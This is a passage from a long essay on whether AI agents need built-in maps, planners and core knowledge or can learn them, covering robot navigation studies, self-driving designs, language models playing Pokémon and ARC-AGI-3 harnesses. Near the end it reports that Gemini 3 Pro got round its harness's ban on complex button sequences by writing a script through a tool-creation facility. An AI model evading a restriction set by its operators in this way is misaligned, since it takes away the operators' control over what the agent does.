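zₜⁱ = h(xₜ, mᵢ) + vₜ

Here xₜ is the robot's position at time t, uₜ is the motor command or wheel reading, mᵢ is the location of landmark i, and zₜⁱ is the robot's measurement of that landmark. The terms wₜ and vₜ are errors. SLAM software searches for the positions and landmark locations that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual readings, giving more weight to more reliable readings.

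Suppose a robot in a corridor measures a door 5.0 metres ahead. Its wheel sensors record a movement of 1.0 metre towards the door, but it then measures the door at 4.2 metres, so the readings disagree by 20 centimetres. If all three readings are equally reliable, SLAM software spreads the error evenly among them and places the robot 0.93 metres from its starting point and the door 5.07 metres from it. Small errors still build up over a long route, so the software also checks whether the robot has returned to a place it visited earlier, and uses the match to correct the whole map.

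Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, used a map divided into cells that each cover 5 by 5 centimetres of floor. Separate layers mark obstacles, explored areas, the robot's present and past positions, and each kind of object. A trained detector labels the objects in the camera image, and a depth sensor is used to place them on the map.

The classical robot uses frontier exploration, heading for the nearest boundary between explored and unexplored space until it detects the target. Its planner then resembles one that numbers grid cells outward, but it estimates real distances instead of counting cells. For a goal three cells east and four cells north across open floor, counting gives 7, while this planner gives about 5. After each action, the robot updates the map and plans again.

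Apart from the detector, this software works before any training. Position tracking, frontier exploration and planning are therefore built-in routines that share the map as a common format.

### End-to-end and modular agents

An end-to-end agent replaces all four steps with one trained network that takes camera images and a goal and outputs the next action. It has no separate map, so whatever it retains about the building has to be in the network's memory, usually a recurrent layer that updates its contents at every step.

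A modular agent keeps the division into parts and trains some of them. The modular agent that Gervet and colleagues tested differs from their classical robot only in how it chooses where to explore. Every 25 steps, a network trained by reinforcement learning uses the map to pick a promising place to look for the object, and the planner handles the steps in between. In a run of 500 steps, the network makes 20 decisions, while an end-to-end agent makes 500, so it is much easier to work out from the final result which decisions were good.

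### Reaching a point in simulated buildings

In simulation, whether trained agents beat classical ones has depended on how much practice the trained agents get. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) recount that classical agents won a 2019 comparison in which the trained agents had 5 million steps of experience. A second team then gave the trained agents 75 million steps, and they won. Wijmans and colleagues extended training to 2.5 billion steps, equivalent to about 80 years of experience at one step per second. This took just under three days on 64 graphics processors.

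The agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues had a depth camera but no map. They reached the goal in more than 99% of attempts in one set of new buildings. The best agent's SPL (success weighted by path length) was 0.97 there and 0.95 in another set, which means its routes were close to the shortest possible. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned how people typically lay out homes and offices, which is knowledge the classical planner lacks.

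However, a sensor gave the agents their exact position and heading, so they did not need to solve the localisation half of SLAM. When Wijmans and colleagues removed this sensor and used an ordinary colour camera, the agents reached an SPL of only 0.15 after 2.5 billion steps of training.

The other help was in the reward. Apart from a bonus at the end, the agent received at each step

r = −Δd − 0.01

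where Δd is the change in the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal. Suppose the goal is 1 metre away behind a wall, but 12 metres away through the door. A quarter-metre step along the route to the door earns 0.24, while pushing against the wall costs 0.01. Computing d requires a complete map and a shortest-path calculation, and the simulator has both. The finished agent contains no planner, but a planner supplied its reward throughout training. This is like the songbird in Byrnes's example, which can judge a song before it can sing it. A robot that had to learn in a building nobody had mapped could not get this reward.

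Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, studied navigation without the position sensor and with realistic noise in the camera and motors. Early map-free agents had succeeded only about 5% of the time in this setting. Partsey and colleagues first showed that an agent with a noisy camera and motors but exact position data succeeded in 99.8% of attempts, so the noise was not the main obstacle.

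They then trained a second network to estimate the robot's movement from pairs of successive images, and gave the agent these estimates in place of the sensor readings. To get more training data, they mirrored the images and reversed the order of some pairs, since a left turn played backwards is a right turn. The success rate on the standard benchmark reached 94%, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier published result. An older system that used SLAM had reached 64.5%, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021).

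Partsey and colleagues also estimated how much a map could have added. A planner with the true map of the building, driving the same noisy robot, scored an SPL of 0.84. Their agent, which had exact position data but no map or planner, scored 0.80. This is strong evidence that a navigating agent does not need an explicit map, at least for reaching a point once. However, the agent isn't fully end-to-end, because its designers trained position tracking and the choice of moves separately, each on its own data.

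### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An agent without a built-in map might still form one. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues tested this in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), using simulated agents with no camera or sense of touch. The agents received the goal's coordinates and a reading of their own movement, and a standard recurrent network with no spatial layout chose their actions.

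These agents reached the goal in 95% of attempts in new houses, with an SPL of 0.63. For comparison, the researchers programmed a simple routine that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets. They even gave it the better direction to turn at each wall. The routine always reached the goal, but it took less efficient paths than the learned agents, and its SPL was only 0.46.

The blind agents also followed walls, and they detected collisions from forward moves that produced the wrong change in position. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in an agent's memory were enough to tell collisions from other moves with 96% accuracy.

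To find out how the agents navigated, Wijmans and colleagues restricted the agents' memory. With only the latest reading, the agents almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until memory covered about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of travel. In another experiment, the researchers let one agent reach a goal, copied its memory into a second agent, and had the second agent make the same trip. The second agent did far better than it would have without the copied memory and skipped many of the first agent's detours. The researchers could also decode a fairly detailed floor plan from the agents' memory.

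The transplant is better evidence than the decoding because the second agent can take a shortcut only if the transplanted memory contains something that helps it act. A decoder can learn what houses usually look like and fill in some of the floor plan itself. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) adds that the decoding result does not extend to agents with rich visual input.

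The maps the agents learned in memory also kept what mattered for reaching the goal and lost the detours. That is efficient for a single trip, but a household robot may later need to return to a room it passed on the way somewhere else, and a classical map would still contain that room.

General learning machinery produced this skill only under some training conditions. When the researchers trained a blind agent in one house, with coordinates that always meant the same places, it memorised the routes. It then succeeded in every attempt in that house and in none elsewhere. Agents learned to navigate unfamiliar houses when they practised in many houses, with a new coordinate system for each attempt. The designer's choice of training conditions provided some of what a built-in map would otherwise have provided.

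### Trials in six homes

To test whether success in simulation carries over to real buildings, Gervet and colleagues took a small wheeled robot to six homes it had never seen. They gave each type of agent 60 attempts to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. An attempt failed if the robot took more than 200 steps or collided more than 20 times. The modular agent succeeded in 90% of attempts, the classical one in 80%, and the end-to-end one in 23%.

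The modular agent led the classical one by six attempts, which could well be chance. The end-to-end agent trailed in every home, and by too much for chance to explain. It often detected the target but failed to stop near it, or went back to places it had already searched.

Gervet and colleagues summarise the result as a drop from 77% in simulation to 23% in reality, but the two figures come from different networks. They trained four versions of the end-to-end agent and tested each in a single home, with ten attempts in the real home and ten in a simulated copy.

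| End-to-end version | Simulated benchmark | Simulated copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: benchmark's camera settings, detector trained on simulated images | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| 2: robot's own camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3: as 2, with a detector trained on real images | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 4: as 3, but trained only by imitating people | 48% | 50% | 30% |

Version 4 was tested in all six real homes, where its success rate was 23%, down from 48% in simulation. The version that scored 77% in simulation was tested in only one real home and failed every attempt. Training the detector on simulated images and adding reinforcement learning after imitation both raised the score in simulation and lowered it in the real home. A designer who picked the best agent in simulation would therefore have picked one of the two worst for the real home.

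Krantz, Gervet and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, set a harder task, in which the robot has to find one particular object shown in a photograph. They built a modular agent entirely from existing parts. It uses frontier exploration, a trained network that matches points in the photograph to points in the camera view, another that outlines the object, and the same kind of planner as before. The agent needed no training for the task, apart from the setting of a threshold for what counts as a match. It succeeded in 88% of attempts in a real home and an office.

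In simulation, the same modular agent succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 25% for the best end-to-end agent. The end-to-end agent had trained on the same kind of simulated images, so a difference between simulated and real images cannot explain its lower success rate. But the modular agent also had powerful image-matching software already trained elsewhere. Because the agents differed in both recognition and planning, the comparison does not show how much of the modular agent's lead came from its map and planner.

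### What the failures reveal about planning

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end agent's poorer results in the six-home trial to differences between simulated and real images, so the trial does not prove that a robot needs a built-in planner. A couch in a scanned 3D model looks different from a real couch, but both become the same marked cells on a map. The modular agent's exploration network receives only the map, so it can use in a real home what it learned in a simulated one. The end-to-end network receives the camera images directly, so the differences affect it.

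In a test of detectors alone, one trained on simulated images had an average precision of 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. A detector processes one image at a time, but a navigating agent has to act on hundreds in a row, so its errors can accumulate.

Version 4 was already 33 points behind the modular agent in simulation, so the change of images does not explain its whole deficit. Version 1 was only four points behind in simulation, so a network can learn to search a home about as well as the modular agent, as long as the images resemble those it trained on. This network's skill did not transfer, but that doesn't show that planning cannot be learned.

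The modular agent had trouble with perception too. Five of its six failures in real homes came from the depth sensor, whose errors left a correctly working planner with a wrong map. For example, noise made an open doorway look blocked, and reflections in mirrors and televisions corrupted the map.

A better test would give an end-to-end agent images in which each pixel has an object label instead of a colour. Such images should look much the same in simulation and reality, and the network would still have to learn its own memory and planning. Gervet and colleagues mention this experiment but did not run it. If that agent succeeded in real homes, the modular design's advantage would come from its simplified input, not its planner.

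Some modular agents already use a trained network in place of the classical pipeline's planner. In *Learning Modular Policy for Multi-Floor Object Navigation*, Zhai, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches simulated buildings with several floors. The agent keeps a map and chooses goals on it, but a pretrained PointGoal network drives the agent to each goal. They found that the agent failed mainly at recognising objects and climbing stairs, not at deciding where to go.

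### Real robots since the six-home trial

End-to-end agents have since done much better on real robots. *The One RING* (2024), by Ainaz Eftekhar and colleagues, describes an agent trained only in simulation, with randomly varied robot bodies and cameras. It had no map and averaged 79% success on four kinds of real robot. The variation probably helped by keeping the network from relying on one camera's view, as the end-to-end agents of 2022 seem to have done.

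Other systems start from foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of text and images. In *NaVILA* (2024), An-Chieh Cheng and colleagues trained a vision-language model to turn camera images and a written route into short commands, such as "turn right 30 degrees." A second trained network carries out the commands by moving a legged robot's joints. Cheng's team reported 88% success on 25 real-world instructions. The written route supplies part of the plan, so following it takes less planning than searching an unfamiliar house for a bed.

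The near-total failure of 2022 was therefore not a general limit of agents without maps. End-to-end results are now in the same range as the classical robot's 80%, but it is hard to say whether the gap has closed, because these trials used different robots, buildings and tasks, and modular agents may have improved as well. Nobody seems to have repeated the six-home comparison with current agents of both kinds.

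Many recent systems keep the classical pipeline and use a foundation model only to choose where to look. In *EfficientNav* (2025), a language model receives a list of the objects the robot has seen, with their coordinates, and a target such as a television. It selects the object to visit next. Language models suit this step because it requires knowledge of what people keep in which room.

*NavProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach on a real robot. The system chooses goals and checks whether it has reached them, while standard software packages estimate the robot's position and drive it to each goal. The paper gives no success rate for the real robot, so the demonstration is evidence more of what engineers find convenient than of what works best.

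Researchers remain interested in end-to-end agents partly because maps have practical drawbacks. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AION*, consider map-based agents a mature solution on the ground when perception and localisation are accurate. But position estimates from cameras drift indoors, and three-dimensional maps take a lot of computation, so they designed a drone agent without a map. They call it end-to-end, although it consists of two separately trained networks, one for exploring and one for approaching the target. A fixed rule switches to the second network once the agent has detected the target twice. They tested the agent only in simulators.

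### Spatial structure without a routine

AION's two networks are useless before training, but the designer chose the division between them. Several experiments have tested this kind of structure, which suits navigation but contains no procedure for it.

One experiment concerns memory. Suppose a robot sees a door 3 metres straight ahead. If it turns left by 90 degrees, the door is 3 metres to its right, and if it then rolls forward 1 metre, the door is also 1 metre behind it. A classical map stores the door once and moves only the robot. A recurrent network that remembers things relative to the robot must update every remembered position after each move. For a point p, the update is

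p′ = Rp + t

where R is a rotation and t a shift, both of which depend on how the robot moved.

Yang and colleagues found that standard recurrent networks are good at remembering the order of events but poor at this kind of updating. They modified the network's memory units to make such transformations easier to learn, but did not supply the formula. Agents with the modified memory navigated 23.5% better overall than those with standard recurrent memory, and 29.6% better than trained agents that received an explicit map. The agents with modified memory also ran on a real robot with wheeled legs, without further training.

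In these tests, a bias towards spatial memory helped more than a ready-made map. Both agents learned to act by reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares two kinds of memory and does not test a classical planner. The modified memory is much like an empty map module. It does nothing useful before training, but it is more specialised than a bias towards locality or simplicity.

Another kind of structure is the division of an agent into parts. Ruiyi Zhang, Xaq Pitkow and Dora Angelaki studied this in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024). Their agents steered across an open virtual plain towards a target that appeared only briefly. The researchers had also given this task to macaques. To succeed, an agent must keep estimating its position relative to the remembered target from noisy information about its own movement.

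Some of their agents had separate networks for estimating the situation, judging how good it was, and choosing an action. Others mixed these jobs in less specialised networks. No agent started with a map, a planner or a rule for combining evidence. The agents with separate networks learned better, and they coped better when the researchers pushed them off course or changed how strongly the controls responded. They also learned to weight their predictions and new observations by how uncertain each was, which is close to the statistically ideal method.

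This is a clear middle case, because the designer chose which jobs to separate and training supplied all the content. The same division could suit many tasks, since almost any agent has to estimate its situation and choose actions. However, the experiment used an open plain with no walls or rooms, so it does not show that this structure would be enough to navigate a building.

Dividing an agent into parts also need not limit what it can do. In their work on buildings with several floors, Zhai and colleagues split one decision into two, first which floor to search and then where on that floor to go:

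P(spot) = P(floor) × P(spot given floor)

Every spot is on exactly one floor, so any set of probabilities over spots can take this form. Under idealised assumptions, the divided agent can therefore represent everything the undivided one can, and the division affects only what is easy to learn. A fixed planner is more restrictive, because training cannot change the routes it picks on a given map.

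### Grid cells and networks that imitate them

Brains offer a possible model for built-in spatial structure. Researchers discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The spacing of the lattice differs between groups of cells.

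A one-dimensional example shows how such cells could encode position. Suppose one group's activity repeats every 3 metres and another's every 4 metres. At 5 metres along a corridor, the animal is 2 metres into the first group's cycle and 1 metre into the second's, and no other point in the first 12 metres gives the same pair. When the animal walks 1 metre, both readings advance by 1 metre. Together, the two groups can track position over a longer distance than either could alone by adding up the animal's movements, which is called path integration.

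In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to turn information about speed and turning into the activity of simulated place cells, which fire at one place each, and of cells that signal the direction of the head. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to fire in grid-like patterns, similar to those of grid cells in the brain. An agent that used this network learned to navigate mazes and took shortcuts when new doors opened. Silencing the grid-like units made it navigate worse.

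Ben Sorscher and colleagues offered an explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (2019). They showed mathematically that training a network to predict certain kinds of place-cell activity favours repeating patterns, and favours a triangular lattice in particular if the units' activity cannot be negative. If this happened in most networks that learn path integration, it would support the view that general learning finds the brain's spatial code without anyone building it in.

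Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration with many different settings. Nearly all learned to track position, but only about a tenth developed anything grid-like. The patterns depended on how the experimenters had designed the simulated place cells, including the exact shape and width of each cell's firing area. Networks trained to output coordinates instead of place-cell activity did not develop grids.

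In *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues argued in reply that their theory had already predicted which settings would produce grids, and that many of their critics' networks fell outside those settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that this confirmed their point, since the special settings have nothing to do with path integration itself. They also found that the theory predicted the outcomes only loosely.

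Despite the tone of their exchange, the two sides agree that grid-like patterns appear under some training targets and not others, and that the experimenters choose the targets. Sorscher and colleagues can reasonably claim to have explained when the patterns appear, but their explanation does not show that learning to navigate generally produces them. The grid experiments are therefore poor evidence that a few general biases are enough to produce the brain's code for space.

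They are better evidence about position tracking, which almost all of the 11,000 networks learned without any grid-like code. But the training data included the correct position, in some form, at every moment. A simulator can provide that automatically, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar building would need something like SLAM to get it.

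## Deployed systems: cars, language-model agents and puzzle benchmarks

Companies that build AI systems also have to decide which parts to write by hand and which to train. Their products have to work outside the laboratory, so these decisions are useful evidence of what engineers now find worth building in. However, companies disclose only part of their designs and have products to promote.

### Self-driving cars

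The older approach to self-driving resembled the classical robot's pipeline. Developers divided driving into many components and wrote most of them by hand, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The British company Wayve instead trains one transformer to handle the whole driving task. The company argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

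Tesla also replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, said that the modular code was much easier to debug but that putting human values into code proved very difficult. For example, a driver has to weigh a passenger's comfort against a cyclist's space, and few people could write down how much of one to give up for the other. Elluswamy's reason differs from Sutton's objection to hand-written knowledge, because Tesla's engineers struggled to write the knowledge down at all.

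Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the system's components pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is set by training. During training, corrections flow back through all the components, as they would in a single network. But the system also represents objects, their attributes and the elements of a road map in a fixed format. Waymo's designers decided in advance that the world contains objects and roads, and the network learns to find them. In Marcus's formula, this structure belongs to *r*, the innate formats, and it resembles the robot's empty map module more than its planner.

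*Waymo AI*, an independent write-up of Waymo's account, adds that a separate safety validator checks the driving model on board the car. The write-up presumes that this validator is not learned. If so, the validator is the clearest built-in routine in the design.

Waymo's researchers describe EMMA, their driving network based on Google's Gemini model, as end-to-end, but its route across the city comes from outside the network. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, shows that EMMA receives camera images, a description of the car's recent motion, and a command from a router, such as "turn left" or "go straight". It then handles the traffic by outputting the points that the car should drive through next. Leaving the route to a separate program is sensible, since a shortest-path program takes little compute and finds the exact answer once somebody has mapped the roads.

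Waymo argues that its structured design is safer. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. He said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, or produce false output with no basis in their input. By then Waymo's cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver, which is good evidence that a design with structured components can work on a large scale.

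The record does not establish that the structure made the cars safe. Waymo's cars carry laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. The companies also differ in the streets they serve and in whether a person sits ready to take over. Fatal crashes are too rare to be much help in comparing two designs. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, 200 million miles would bring two or three deaths. To isolate the effect of the design, someone would have to run the same cars on the same streets, with the same sensors and training data, and remove the object and road representations from half of them.

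Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo was trying to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets, which also gave it a reason to publish when it did.

### Language models playing Pokémon

Language-model agents make it easier to see which parts are learned and which the designer supplied, because much of what the designer supplies is in the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Pokémon games became a popular test for such agents in 2025. The player walks through a large world of towns, caves and mazes, so an agent has to find its way as well as win battles and solve puzzles.

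Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that year after 406 hours. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, the harness gave it selected data from the game's memory and a text map of the places it had explored. Gemini could also hand tasks to a "Pathfinder", which planned routes through difficult areas, and a "Boulder Puzzle Strategist", which worked out how to move rocks. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), which discusses Google's report on the model, describes these as the only two tools Gemini needed.

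Each helper was another copy of Gemini, so its skill at finding routes came from training rather than from a ready-made search program like the classical robot's planner. Map-keeping, however, was a built-in routine, because the harness recorded the map as Gemini explored. The boulder helper's role was the most specific thing the designer supplied. It served one puzzle in one game, and the designer would have had to know about that puzzle in advance to think of it.

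The harness also had to manage Gemini's memory. A language model's context is the text it can draw on at one time, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans, so roughly every 100 actions the harness summarised older messages. Such summaries would help in almost any long task.

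Anthropic's Claude had meanwhile completed only a small part of a Pokémon game in 35,000 actions. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warns against crediting Gemini's lead to its map and helpers, because the two models played under different conditions. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran Claude's attempt. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran Gemini's and was still changing the harness during the run. If a designer watches where an agent gets stuck and adds what it needs there, the agent's final success depends partly on the designer's knowledge of the game. Nobody seems to have run the same model with and without the pathfinder.

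Newer models seem to need less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only what was on the screen. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the same game from screenshots. FireRed is a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red, which is nearly identical to the game Gemini played. If these descriptions are complete, the newer models beat the game without data from its memory or a ready-made map.

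This fits Sutton's bitter lesson. But players have published walkthroughs of these games for decades, and the models have probably trained on some of them, so finishing FireRed is unlike exploring a building nobody has described. OpenAI also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which is harder to attribute to memory because the game was released after the model's training data ended. But Slay the Spire 2 is a card game and tests little of the spatial skill that the Pokémon map supplied.

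### Core knowledge and the ARC puzzles

The ARC benchmarks bear more directly on core knowledge. Chollet wanted the principles of core knowledge hard-coded, and in 2019 he designed the first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to require no other knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

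Learning methods soon overtook hand-written knowledge in the ARC contests. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the 2020 winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, an approach that dominated for about three years. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights using the examples in the puzzle it has to solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its designers had trained a fairly small language model on artificially generated puzzles. Those puzzles also contain human knowledge of the test, so the designers had partly moved that knowledge from the program into the data.

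The foundation suspects that the large companies have trained their models on similar material, intentionally or not. It found that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, correctly used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the mapping nor ARC. A model trained on very many similar puzzles may need little ability to adapt to a new one. High scores on the older tests are therefore weak evidence about what a learner needs.

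ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers built the games using only objects, basic geometry, simple physics and agents with goals. They left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also deliberately made the private games, used for official scores, different from the public ones.

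The score measures how few actions a player needs, and its designers adapted it from the SPL measure that researchers use for navigation. In simplified form, the score for one level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing.

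ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, but this does not mean that every person can. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The best model scored 0.5% at release, and scores have since risen rapidly. The table lists results for the public and held-back games separately. It also distinguishes the minimal official set-up from harnesses that use a provider's own memory features.

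| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Held back | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Held back | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Held back | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Official (Standard) | Held back | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Provider Adapter | Held back | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter | Held back | 99.9% |
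| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with its memory settings | Public | 38.3% |

### What the two harnesses supply

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the highest figures for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It gives results for two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next. When the record grows long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version.

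The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore came from a different harness, not from progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the two models had used different harnesses. On the official harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

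Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting old messages roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games.

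Context management is general support rather than a routine for solving puzzles. It contains nothing about grids, objects or goals, would help in any long task, and achieves nothing without a trained model. The difference between the harnesses may overstate how much a learner needs context management. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something they learned to rely on. A model trained without that access might have learned to write better notes.

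Other harnesses contain advice about the games. The foundation hired researchers to build such harnesses around three public games and then tried them on other public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. The harness evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and was useless in others, which is the usual drawback of a specific routine.

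ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows a similar contrast on the public games. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3%. Another harness, with general tools for memory and running code, scored 5.2%. The two entries may have used different models, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the added knowledge helped.

A later claim suggests that general tools can now achieve much more. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's general-purpose harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The test probably used the public games, since outsiders cannot freely test on the others. The foundation does not accept public scores as a measure of progress, because anyone can study those games while building a harness. Strands Agents also has an interest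 in promoting its harness. Its result is still consistent with Astra's in suggesting that the model could do far more than its official score indicated.

### What the scores imply about hard-coding

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra has no hard-coded system for objects, agents or geometry. If that is correct, its scores are strong evidence that a machine can solve puzzles based on core knowledge without having that knowledge built in. Chollet's recommendation is wrong if he meant that hard-coding is necessary.

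A weaker version of his argument survives, that hard-coding would reduce the experience a learner needs. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes within a game. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. But the score excludes everything Astra learned in training, which included far more text than any person could read. The human testers, like the people who played Frostbite, also had decades of experience. So we can't tell from either result how quickly a learner would acquire the idea of a lasting object from nothing, or how much a built-in version would help.

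A proper test would compare models that differ only in core knowledge, with a control group like the one in the training experiments on locality. OpenAI has published no such comparison for Astra, and outsiders cannot reconstruct one because they do not know what the model was trained on. Astra may have been trained on games like those in the test, although simple memorisation is less likely because the public and private games differ.

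The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also holds that a future AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task. This is compatible with Chollet's 2019 position, since core knowledge applies to many tasks while a strategy for one game does not.

### Routines that models write for themselves

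An agent can also write routines that its designer did not supply. In a further trial, ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It later added one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements, and it wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such tools, so the result reflects both the model and its software.

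The maze program does the same kind of work as a robot's built-in planner, but nobody at OpenAI or ARC Prize had to anticipate that this game would need one. The harness supplied a place to run code, which is useful in a much wider range of tasks. The maze program is not a built-in routine by the test of usefulness before learning, because it did not exist until a trained model wrote it.

Even when it couldn't run code, Astra tracked its situation in its own compact notation. One note gave the turn number and the player's coordinates, and recorded that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. A classical robot's software keeps a similar record, but in a format that engineers chose beforehand.

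Smaller models can work this way too. ARC Prize gave its first mid-competition prize of 2026 to "The Duck", by Tufa Labs, in which a small open-source language model plays by writing and running Python code. The designers still supplied part of the solution, because their software turns each state of the game into Python variables. Another entry on the community leaderboard, DreamTeam, scored 38.1% on the public games with six agents in roles fixed by its designers. The agents wrote and revised a working model of each game as they played.

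*Continual Harness* describes an agent that also revises its own harness, both at regular intervals and whenever it loses or reaches a new level. The agent rates its confidence in each memory entry from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a repeatedly confirmed rule), which reduces the risk that it will act on an early mistake. The designers chose when the agent revises its harness and how it records confidence, but the agent learns the rules themselves from play.

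These programs are weaker evidence for general learning than they first appear. Shortest-path methods are in many textbooks and code collections, so a model that writes a maze solver has probably learned from people how to write one. Human programmers worked out the procedure, and the model recognises when a game calls for it and adapts it to the rules. A designer therefore does not have to guess which routines an agent will need, but the programs do not show that a learner without access to human writing would have discovered the procedure.

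A designer also has less control over routines that the agent writes. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's harness prohibited complex sequences of button presses, which the model needed to rename its Pokémon. The harness also had a general facility for defining new tools, and Gemini got round the restriction by using it to write a script that entered the whole sequence at once.

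## What animal and human brains have in place before experience

The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and both sides of the debate cite it as proof that their design works. Those who want to build more into an AI point to newborn animals, many of which can walk, hunt or hide almost at once. Those who want to build in less point to the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles vision, speech and planning with a similar structure throughout. Both observations are sound, but it is harder to find out which part of the brain produces an early skill and whether the animal has already had a chance to learn it.

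### Zador's argument from the genome

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Even a child who asked the name of something every second, day and night, would collect only about 30 million labelled examples in a year, and colts and spiders have far less time to learn.

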